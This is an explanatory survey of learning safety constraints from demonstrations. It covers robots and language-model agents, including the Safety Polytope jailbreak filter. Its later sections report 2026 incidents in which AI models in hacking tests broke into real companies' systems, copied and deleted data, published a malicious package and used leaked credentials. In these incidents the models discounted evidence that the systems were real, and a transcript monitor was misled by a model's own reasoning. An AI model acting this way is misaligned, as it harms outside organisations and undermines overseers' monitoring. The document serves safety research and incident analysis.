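Lindner and colleagues prove two propositions against using inverse reinforcement learning when experts obey constraints. Both use an example with two actions, which we can picture as two corridors whose floors can each take at most half of the traffic. The only safe policy sends half of the traffic down each.

Inverse reinforcement learning has to give both corridors the same reward, or an even split would not be optimal. Sending every trip down the left corridor then earns just as much reward, but it breaks the limit. This can happen because an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a constrained problem may require randomness. The first proposition is that in some problems, every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could return has unsafe optimal policies.

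The other proposition shows that a single penalty function may not work across tasks, even when the task rewards are known. Suppose one task gives a reward of 1 for either corridor, and another gives 0 for the left and 1 for the right. To make an even split between the corridors optimal, the first task needs equal penalties on both, and the second needs a penalty on the right corridor that is larger by 1. No single penalty function meets both conditions. A constrained learner keeps the same costs and limits for both tasks but can weight the costs differently, for example by giving the right corridor's cost a weight of 0 in the first task and 1 in the second.

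Both proofs depend on limits that allow some use of each corridor. If certain actions are forbidden, one large penalty can work for every task whose rewards stay within a known range. The propositions therefore show a weakness of penalties mainly for soft constraints, and Yue and colleagues' example shows that a learned cost can also fail for those.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a penalty can be exactly right in its original setting. If the expert also gets a suitable bonus for acting randomly, the constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one with the reward

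$$r-\sum_i \xi_i^{*}\,c_i ,$$

where ξᵢ* is the right weight for each cost cᵢ. In the corridor example, the bonus makes an even split the only optimal policy. But the weights depend on the original task, dynamics and limits, so there is no guarantee that the modified reward will work when these change. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward can generalise to arbitrary new dynamics and constraints only if it matches the true reward up to a constant.

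In Lindner and colleagues' driving simulation, policies based on learned penalties broke the constraints substantially more often when the car had a new task. The researchers think the penalties were probably no longer the right size. They also took demonstrations recorded among very defensive drivers and tested what was learned from them among very aggressive ones. CoCoRL, which stays within a convex safe set, remained safe, but an idealised imitator did not.

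### Reusing a penalty as a constraint

Hugessen and colleagues anticipated the objection about transfer and argue that a function learned as a penalty can still serve as a constraint, with a new multiplier for each task. In the grid example with a goal worth 20, a multiplier of 2 raises the penalty from 3 to 6, which makes the direct route worth 3.8, less than the detour's 4.8. A constrained reinforcement learning algorithm can find such a multiplier by raising it whenever the policy exceeds the limit.

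Yue and colleagues' theorem against penalties assumes that the penalty keeps its old size, so it doesn't refute this argument. The disagreement is therefore more about how to use the learned function than about how to learn it.

The function must still be suitable as a constraint. A bonus for taking the detour would explain the expert's choice as well as a penalty on the forbidden cell would, but no multiplier can turn that bonus into a ban. Hugessen and colleagues therefore push the learned costs to be positive, so that they can only discourage the agent. Someone must also set a limit on the learned cost, since a neural network will rarely output exactly zero for every safe state.

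*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) sets this limit at the highest learned cost of any step in the demonstrations. Its method also works without being given the task reward. It learns one overall reward, then searches a family of simple task rewards for the one that explains the most of the expert's behaviour. The rest of the overall reward becomes the constraint, which the user can combine with a new task reward and a new multiplier.

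In one simulated task, a robot had to carry an object on a tray without letting the object tilt by more than 15°. Jang and colleagues trained the method on 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and tested it in 6,000 settings with three types of object. Half of the settings had random start and goal positions. The objects behaved differently on the tray, but the 15° limit applied to all of them. Across this and two other simulated tasks, the method's success rate in new scenarios was up to 72% higher than that of the next best method.

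### The hazard or the point of no return

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres, and one that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 20. If there is a wall ahead, both cars have the same failure set, the states in which the car has hit the wall. But at that speed, a safe driver stays at least 40 metres from the wall in the first car and at least 20 metres from it in the second.

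These larger regions are the backward reachable tubes, the states from which each car can no longer avoid the wall. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) also distinguishes satisfying a constraint now from being able to keep satisfying it.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under certain assumptions, inverse constraint learning recovers the tube. They first show that safe demonstrations cannot be used to distinguish the tube from the failure set, because the best policies are the same whichever one the expert avoids. An expert who always avoids the wall never enters the tube, since a crash would then be certain, and one who always avoids the tube never hits the wall, since the tube contains it.

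The next step explains why the algorithm picks the tube. In Kim and colleagues' game, the learner initially has no constraint. The algorithm then trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier is

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where ρ(s) measures how often each of them visits state s. The proof assumes that both get a bonus for acting randomly, so the learner visits every state and the expert visits every state outside the tube. The value of ĉ is therefore infinite inside the tube, where the expert never goes, and finite everywhere else. A single round of the game is enough.

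This requires a perfect learning algorithm and an expert who visits every safe state, including an empty corner of the warehouse where no driver has reason to go. With several tasks, the experts only have to cover the safe states together, but real recordings rarely do. The result also depends on which constraints the program can represent. The driver of the first car may pass a point 10 metres from the wall at 5 metres per second. If the program can forbid positions but not combinations of position and speed, it has to allow that point at every speed, and it will learn where the wall is instead of the tube.

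### An agile and a sluggish car

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car with a position and a heading. It moved forward at 0.6 units per second by default and had to avoid a round obstacle. The agile version could change its speed by up to 1.5 and the sluggish one by up to 0.7. Both had the same turning limits. A disturbance, such as a gust of wind, could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis. When facing the obstacle, the sluggish car can reverse at no more than 0.1, so a strong enough gust will carry it forwards, while the agile car can reverse at up to 0.9 and escape.

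The researchers trained expert policies that were given the obstacle's location, then recorded about 200 demonstrations for each version, with different starts and goals. They ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm on each set. They also computed the true tubes numerically on a grid of 8 million states. The learned constraints resembled the tubes. The forbidden region extended well beyond the obstacle for the sluggish car and nearly matched the obstacle for the agile one. Gaps in the demonstrations caused some of the error.

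Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier studies seemed to recover the failure set because they often used agile machines, for which that set is almost the same as the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. The two sets are probably also almost the same on Yue and colleagues' grids, because an agent on a grid has no momentum and can always stop before a forbidden cell unless a random move takes it in.

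### Using one machine's constraint on another

When a machine uses a constraint learned from another machine, the outcome depends on which machine is more agile and how the constraint is used. A *planner* simulates whole runs with a model of its own machine and rejects any run that would later break the constraint. A simple safety filter may check only whether the next state is allowed. The table shows how far from the wall a car at 20 metres per second starts to slow down in each case.

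| Constraint learned from | Used on | Planner | One-step filter | Distance needed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak brakes (5 m/s²) | Strong brakes (10 m/s²) | 40 m | 40 m | 20 m |
| Strong brakes (10 m/s²) | Weak brakes (5 m/s²) | 40 m | 20 m | 40 m |

In the first row, the car with strong brakes is safe but too cautious. At 30 metres from the wall, it could still stop with 10 metres to spare, but the constraint forbids it from being that close at that speed.

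In the second row, the constraint allows the car with weak brakes to be 25 metres from the wall at full speed. A planner would reject any run that reached that state, because its model shows that the car could not slow down in time to obey the constraint later. The one-step filter lets the car continue to the 20-metre mark, where even full braking would break the constraint, and the car hits the wall at about 14 metres per second.

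Yue and colleagues' guarantee doesn't prevent this crash, because it covers only actions that were already unsafe in the original setting. Driving at 20 metres per second 30 metres from the wall was safe for the car with strong brakes.

Qadri and colleagues derive similar consequences for planners from theory, without training one car under the other's constraint. They expect a sluggish machine to be overcautious with a constraint learned from a moderately agile one. But if the agile machine can do everything the sluggish one can, the sluggish machine is already certain to crash once it enters the agile machine's tube. A perfect planner for the sluggish machine therefore loses nothing by avoiding that tube, as in the second row of the table.

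Learning the tube helps if the machine stays the same. A one-step filter given only the wall's position would brake far too late, but the tube can be used to determine when it should intervene. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses a learned constraint to train such a filter. Qadri and colleagues also expect policy training to need fewer samples, since the tube excludes states from which failure is unavoidable from the start. They compare learning the tube to learning how much future reward each state leads to instead of the reward itself, which makes planning easier but depends on the dynamics.

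### Demonstrations from several machines

Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the hazard itself by collecting demonstrations under various dynamics, learning a constraint from each set, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. Every constraint includes the hazard, so it should remain after the states that are dangerous for only some machines are removed, though they have not tested this.

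In the braking example, combining the two constraints leaves the 20-metre rule of the car with strong brakes, because the tube of the car with weaker brakes contains the other car's tube. A third car that brakes at 20 m/s² would reduce the distance to 10 metres, but some distance would remain unless a car could stop instantly. The proposal should therefore work best with machines that are agile in different ways, such as one that brakes well and one that turns well.

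The combined constraint is also less cautious than any of the separate ones, so it is unsafe to use in a one-step filter for a sluggish machine. Engineers would first have to compute the tube for that machine. If one learned constraint wrongly allows part of the hazard, the combined constraint allows it too, even if all the others forbid it. The method also assumes that every machine has the same failure set. If a floor collapses under a loaded forklift but holds a small robot, the combined constraint would allow both machines onto it.

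### Features that do not depend on the machine

Another option is to learn the constraint from features that mean the same thing for every machine, such as the distance between two objects, and to model each machine's dynamics separately. Qadri and colleagues also suggest this, noting that people who argue that learned rewards transfer often take such features for granted.

*Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) describes a system that learns limits on the distances between tracked points on objects, and separately learns how the points move when the robot acts. A planner combines the two to find a path from a new starting position. Small prediction errors can add up, so the system uses data kept out of training to estimate how large they could be, and keeps an extra margin around the planned path. In principle, a new robot would need a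 new model of its movements but could keep the learned limits.

*ILCL* (2025) infers constraints from demonstrations as logical rules about what must happen and in what order. Agents using the learned rules in new environments violated the true constraints in 7.8% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. The learned rules often differed in form from the true ones but led to similar behaviour.

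A feature must capture whatever makes the new place dangerous, and its safe limit may also depend on the machine. Friction describes how slippery a floor is in any building, but how much friction a robot needs depends on its tyres, load and speed.

### Guarantees for transferable rewards

The theory of transfer is more developed for rewards than for constraints. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that can choose the dynamics under which an expert demonstrates a task, such as the friction or the weight of an object. The learner first tries all the available dynamics in turn, then repeatedly picks those that should reveal most about the parts of the reward it is still unsure of.

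After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the loss from using the learned reward under new dynamics P is at most about

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d_{\star}d_U}{nm}\right)+O\big(g_{\perp}(P)\,B^2\big).$$

The numbers d⋆ and d_U describe how many aspects of the reward the available dynamics can reveal and how hard those aspects are to estimate. The first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. In the second term, B bounds the size of the reward, and g⊥(P) measures how much good behaviour under P depends on aspects that none of the available dynamics reveal. More demonstrations under the same dynamics cannot reduce the second term.

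The researchers tested the method on small random problems with ten sets of training dynamics, then on 1,000 new sets. When the training dynamics all differed from each other to a similar degree, the worst loss after 100 demonstrations was 0.029 if the method chose which dynamics to use, 0.032 if it took them in turn, and 0.182 if all the demonstrations came from a single set. Varying the dynamics therefore mattered much more than choosing them well. The choice mattered more when some of the training dynamics were nearly redundant, with a loss of 0.136 when the method chose the dynamics and 0.196 when it took them in turn.

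These guarantees cover rewards, not constraints. They limit the average reward an agent loses, but a small average loss can include a rare disaster. Villin and colleagues also assume that the expert acts somewhat randomly and without constraints. Their theory covers only finite problems in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that constraints make the expert's reward harder to identify, so the proofs don't apply directly to constrained problems.

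If every violation is treated as a large negative reward to get around this, B has to be at least as large as the penalty, and the second term of the bound grows with the square of B. Making the penalty ten times larger to make violations rarer could therefore make the guarantee a hundred times weaker for dynamics that the demonstrations didn't cover.

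## AI agents whose dangerous states nobody listed

Suppose the warehouse company gives a language model access to its stock database and asks it to remove duplicate records. The model can run commands, read the results and send messages, which makes it an *agent*. It might delete records that an insurer will ask for next year, a danger nobody mentioned because nobody had thought of it.

### When the state is a text and a computer system

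*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) describes writing text as a constrained Markov decision process. The state is all the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The dynamics just add that token to the end of the text, so they are simple and exact, unlike a robot's.

Once an agent has tools, the state includes the computers it acts on as well as the text in its transcript, and that text may be wrong about the computers. If the transcript describes a live database as a test copy, a command that looks harmless could destroy real data.

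The reward is also harder to determine. Inferring a constraint from a shortcut the expert didn't take requires knowing what the expert gave up, such as the drivers' four seconds. If a clerk always spends an extra hour checking with the accounts team before deleting a record, the clerk might be following a rule, or keeping the accounts accurate might be part of the clerk's goal.

Demonstrations for such an agent would be recordings of human work or approved transcripts of earlier agent runs. A reviewer may approve a run long before its harm becomes apparent. If an agent deletes records in January that an insurer requests in December, the transcript will remain among the approved examples for most of the year.

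### A safe region inside a language model

Chen and colleagues' Safety Polytope is the existing method most similar to those for robots. It is based on CoCoRL, which certifies the convex hull of safe demonstrations. The Safety Polytope takes its features from the language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text, so nobody has to choose them by hand.

Computing a convex hull from these activations is hopeless, because the time grows roughly as the number of examples raised to half the number of features. With 4,096 features, that is a power of 2,048. Chen and colleagues instead train a classifier on texts labelled safe or unsafe. A small extra layer, the concept encoder, converts a text's activations into a list of features **f**, and the text counts as safe if

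$$\phi_k\cdot\mathbf f\le\xi_k\quad\text{for every } k=1,\dots,K .$$

Each inequality puts one flat face on the safe region, and a region with flat faces is a polytope. Training adjusts the directions φ and the thresholds ξ to reduce

$$\sum_{\text{safe}}\sum_{k}\max\{0,\ \kappa+\phi_k\cdot\mathbf f-\xi_k\}\;+\;\sum_{\text{unsafe}}\max\{0,\ \kappa-\phi_z\cdot\mathbf f+\xi_z\},$$

plus terms that keep the weights small and most features at zero. A safe text should be inside every face by a margin κ. An unsafe text only has to be outside one face, z, which the algorithm assigns to it.

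The polytope also works as a safety filter while the model generates text. If the activations leave the safe region, the program looks for the closest activations inside it, and the model continues from those.

To test the filter, the researchers used nine *attack methods*, which are ways of wording a harmful request so that a model will answer it. For each model, they trained the polytope on the three most effective methods and tested it on all nine.

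| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no filter | With the filter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed. But under many of the attacks, the filter made Ministral-8B produce incoherent text, which counts as a failed attack even though the text is useless.

These results show that the filter handles new ways of asking for familiar kinds of harm. Testing it on an unseen kind would mean removing a whole category of harm from the training data, which the main experiments don't do. One experiment, which used 330,000 labelled sentences in 14 categories of harm, withheld only the category names from the polytope. Some faces still specialised, one in kidnapping and another in bullying, but the training data included examples from all 14 categories, so the experiment didn't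 test the polytope on an unseen kind of harm.

A follow-up, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026), is further from such a test. It trains a separate set of constraints for each category of harm, so a new category has no constraint until somebody labels examples of it. On Qwen3.5-9B, two faces were enough for 12 of the 14 categories, and accuracy was between 95% and 99% on the 13 categories reported for the instruction-tuned model. The test sentences came from the same distribution as the training sentences.

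In the original polytope's training formula, only unsafe examples pull a face inwards, so the polytope would probably not guard against a kind of harm missing from its training data. Suppose one feature measures violence and another measures whether a command affects a live system. If no training text was unsafe because of the second feature, training creates no face that limits it, and a text can score arbitrarily high on it and still count as safe. CoCoRL would reject such a text for being unlike the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues made the method practical for language models by learning from labelled examples, but they gave up that protection.

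### Recovering written principles from preferences

A different approach produces rules that people can read. Some developers train language models to follow a written constitution, much like the robot constitutions described earlier. Findeis and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from people's choices between pairs of responses to a constitution that would explain them:

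$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n .$$

Here p_o stands for the original choices and p_M(c) for the choices a language model M makes when following the constitution c, which can contain at most n principles. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. A language model proposes principles that could explain the choices.
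2. A second model groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group.
4. It tests how well each remaining principle reproduces people's choices.
5. It drops those that do badly and returns the rest.

A manager could read the principles and notice that they lack a rule about live databases, a gap that would be much harder to spot in a list of activations. But the algorithm is unlikely to supply that rule. If one pair in 1,000 depends on whether a database is live, the right principle can raise agreement by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the limit on length will probably exclude it. If no pair depends on it, the principle can't raise agreement at all. The principles may also describe tastes, such as a liking for short answers, instead of constraints.

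Both approaches evaluate individual texts or responses. Inverse constraint learning infers constraints from a driver's run, but neither approach infers them from a complete record of an agent's work, including its commands and their effects.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking ability, a model must retrieve hidden data (the flag) from a simulated network. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*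 (2026).

In all four cases, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the tests, knew. The instructions also didn't state which systems were off limits.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Over four runs, it copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
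- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it before the registry removed it, less than an hour later. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model couldn't reach its target and broke into an unrelated company's system instead. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.
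- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon a task whose target had become unreachable. When that failed, it carried on and entered outside systems.

Google's Gemini had entered the protected systems of three companies in May, in tests that Irregular also ran. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said the incidents caused no damage and the model stopped after determining that the companies were real. Meta reported a similar case in August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agent got onto the internet on its own.

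Google does not regard Gemini's behaviour as misalignment, a failure of the model to act as its developers intend. In July, Anthropic also considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure, since the models had wrong information about where they were. By September it had concluded that the incidents did involve misalignment. It found that the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued the task recklessly, but it found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to hide anything.

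A separate case supports the September view. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so a hidden connection cannot explain why the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)).

### Evidence that the model set aside

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that it was on the real internet. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by written reasoning that clearly identified the results as signs of the real internet.

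The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, editing what the model saw. Stronger evidence of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model's output mentioned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Only an unambiguous message that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those replays.

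Reminding the model which systems were in scope worked well at first, but the effect faded within a few turns. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% after one further turn of its own activity, and in 40% after three.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates would probably be lower in a fixed environment.

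### What each approach would have needed

Nobody had listed "a simulation with a live internet connection" as a dangerous state, but the hazard was familiar. An attack that is permitted inside the exercise does damage outside it, and early in its run Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". This is therefore better described as a known hazard in changed conditions than as an unseen kind of hazard.

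Nobody appears to have applied the methods for robots to these transcripts, so any claim about how they would have performed is an inference from how each method works.

Inferring the constraint from shortcuts that demonstrators didn't take would have required recordings of human testers who could have reached the flag through a real company's systems but chose not to. Capture-the-flag exercises suit this method better than most office work because the reward is clear. But if the exercises are normally sealed off from outside systems, few testers will have had that option, and the method can't learn the constraint from recordings of testers who didn't. A tester who did stop at the boundary would also have finished without the flag, so anyone who kept only successful runs as demonstrations would have discarded the recording that showed the constraint.

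Developers can deliberately create tasks that tempt a model to cross a boundary. Anthropic now trains models on tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and rewards them only for accepting failure. Qiu and colleagues similarly chose starts and goals that test a suspected boundary, but Anthropic's designers already know which boundary they mean to test. A version of Mythos 5 trained on more of these tasks had a mean score for biased reasoning of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Anthropic left early versions of the tasks out of the released model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, but now considers that decision a mistake.

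A safe set built from approved runs could have flagged the first contact with an outside machine if its features recorded which machines the agent contacted. Features based on the meaning of the text would probably have failed, because designers of these exercises deliberately include realistic details that make a simulated company's website look much like a real one. The Safety Polytope would have another problem, since attacking a computer is the assigned task. Labeling all attacks as unsafe would stop the exercise at the start, but the incident would be missed if they were all labeled safe.

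Anthropic's existing filters are an example of the first outcome. The classifiers that block hacking requests in its public products would have stopped the three incidents it examined in depth, but without detecting what made the situation dangerous. They reacted to the exercise's instructions, within the first few pages of text, and flagged many actions before the models had reached the internet.

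Learning from failures would have required someone to notice the first one. The incident with Opus 4.6 happened in January, the earliest of the other three in April, and Gemini's in May. If anyone had noticed the January incident at the time, checking the network connections might have prevented the rest. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July hadn't noticed anything either.

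An agent built to hold back in new situations would have needed to treat its instructions as possibly wrong. Inverse reward design treats the written reward this way, and the same reasoning would apply to the sentence about internet access. Once the agent had reached what looked like the internet, that sentence was in doubt, as were all the designers' other assumptions. But novelty alone might not have made the agent cautious. Many of the environments in which Claude models train are simulations, so an elaborate simulated internet may have been the more familiar explanation.

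Worst-case planning can fail if the agent estimates the probabilities itself. In one follow-up, researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real. It answered 5%, then lowered the figure to 1% or 2% when they asked why it was proceeding anyway. Suppose an agent like Cohen and Hutter's considers two possible worlds, a simulation and the real internet, and adds worlds to its plan, most likely first, until they cover more than 95% of the probability. If it gives the real internet a 5% chance, the simulation covers exactly 95%, so the agent must plan for the real internet too. Lowering that estimate to 2% puts the simulation above the threshold, and the agent then plans only for a world where it can do no real harm.

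The models had nobody to ask for help, because they worked for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch without any human replies. Nobody knew about the open connection, but a supervisor could have told the models, if asked, whether a particular company was part of the exercise.

General knowledge was the only requirement already met. The copies that saw the evidence piece by piece mostly recognised what it meant, so a separate checker could have worked if it had judged the results without reading the agent's commentary. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which described everything as simulated, and about 50% when it could not. How useful such a checker would be depends on how often it mistook a simulation for the real internet.

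### Whether events without harm get reported

When a model enters a company's systems and leaves without doing damage, the incident is a near miss. Other developers could learn from it if they heard about it, but the law only partly requires anyone to tell them.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident is serious if it leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm. Loss of control,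 for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

On a plain reading, SB 53 would probably not have required a report on Anthropic's four incidents, because there were no reported injuries and Anthropic found no concealment. The European definition is more open to interpretation, since copying a company's user data might breach data protection rules and deleting its records might count as serious harm to property. An intrusion that left everything intact, as Google says its own did, would be harder to fit under that definition.

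Even a dedicated incident monitor can contain conflicting accounts of whether an event caused harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor with machine-written summaries, and it has two entries on the Meta case. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies the same event as harm to property, because the model altered another company's internal systems. If companies had to report only harmful events, whether Meta had to report this one would depend on which description it chose.

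Most of what the public knows comes from voluntary disclosure, which has been uneven. Anthropic published long analyses and one complete transcript, and agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate independently. OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spend six days on its premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined how its agents had coordinated the attack on Hugging Face through a shared message board. Huo (2026) described Meta's first statement as brief and vague in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, though the company promised Fortune (2026) a full retrospective. Google's incidents in May became public only in September, after a newspaper reported them (TechSpot, *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*, 2026).

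In an August letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and disclosure requirements before a more serious incident occurs. The strongest argument for including harmless events is that harm depends partly on luck. Mythos 5's package could have reached a hospital, but according to Anthropic, the 15 systems that installed it probably all belonged to security companies that test new software in isolation.

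Broad reporting may also lead companies to look for fewer problems if every discovery becomes public, and an authority that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook the important ones. Companies also cannot report intrusions they haven't noticed. Anthropic missed the January incident in its first search. To look for others, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look.

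Incident counts are also hard to interpret without the number of runs they came from. The Decoder describes a May 2026 METR report that documented 44 incidents at four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Such a list can show what kinds of things go wrong, but not how often. Anthropic's July review found incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, a rough rate of one in 23,500. A random sample of 300 runs would have had about a 1% chance of including one of them. In the British tests, where the internet was open by design, the rate was about one in five. Road-safety researchers can extrapolate from near misses to crashes because time to collision measures how close each near miss came to being a crash. No comparable measure exists for an agent inside someone else's computer.

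Early reports can also present a near miss as a success. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model had recognised a real target and stopped on its own. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time. Anthropic now thinks the outcome may have been lucky. It also regrets making strong claims in July about what its models believed, based only on what they had written.

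### Whether results from robots carry over

The limits on what demonstrations can reveal have the strongest case for carrying over from robots to AI agents, because their proofs don't depend on physical details such as wheels or friction. A computer network would produce the same transcripts whether it was sealed or had an open connection that no demonstrator came across, just as a warehouse produces the same recordings with or without a lift shaft. The finding that a fixed penalty fails when the reward grows is equally general.

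Safety guarantees are harder to transfer to AI agents because they rest on assumptions about features and distance. Robey and colleagues' barrier functions require danger to change gradually between recorded states, and Plaut and colleagues' help-seeking agent requires similar situations to carry similar risks. These assumptions are plausible for a robot half a metre from where a driver has been. But changing a single character in a command can make it affect the live database instead of the test one. A measure of distance could in principle separate the two commands, but choosing it requires knowing that the difference matters.

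A second difference is that a language-model agent adds its own account of the situation to the transcript, and that account can mislead a monitor, as Mythos 5's did. A robot's range finder, by contrast, measures the distance to a wall regardless of what the controller is computing. An agent's equivalent of the measured positions in Brunke and colleagues' filter would be a record of network connections that the agent cannot edit. Such a record could reveal contact with outside systems, but not a harmful command on a machine that the agent is allowed to use.

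Practice in simulation may also mean something different for AI agents, because they can sometimes tell that it is simulated. Anwar and colleagues let a simulated learner cross a bridge where the real world has a lion, and their method doesn't depend on whether the learner can tell that the lion is missing. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result doesn't show how they would act on the real internet. The Mythos 5 incident shows that a model can also reach that conclusion when it is wrong. Good behaviour in a test that looks real would therefore be better evidence than harmless mistakes in one that doesn't.
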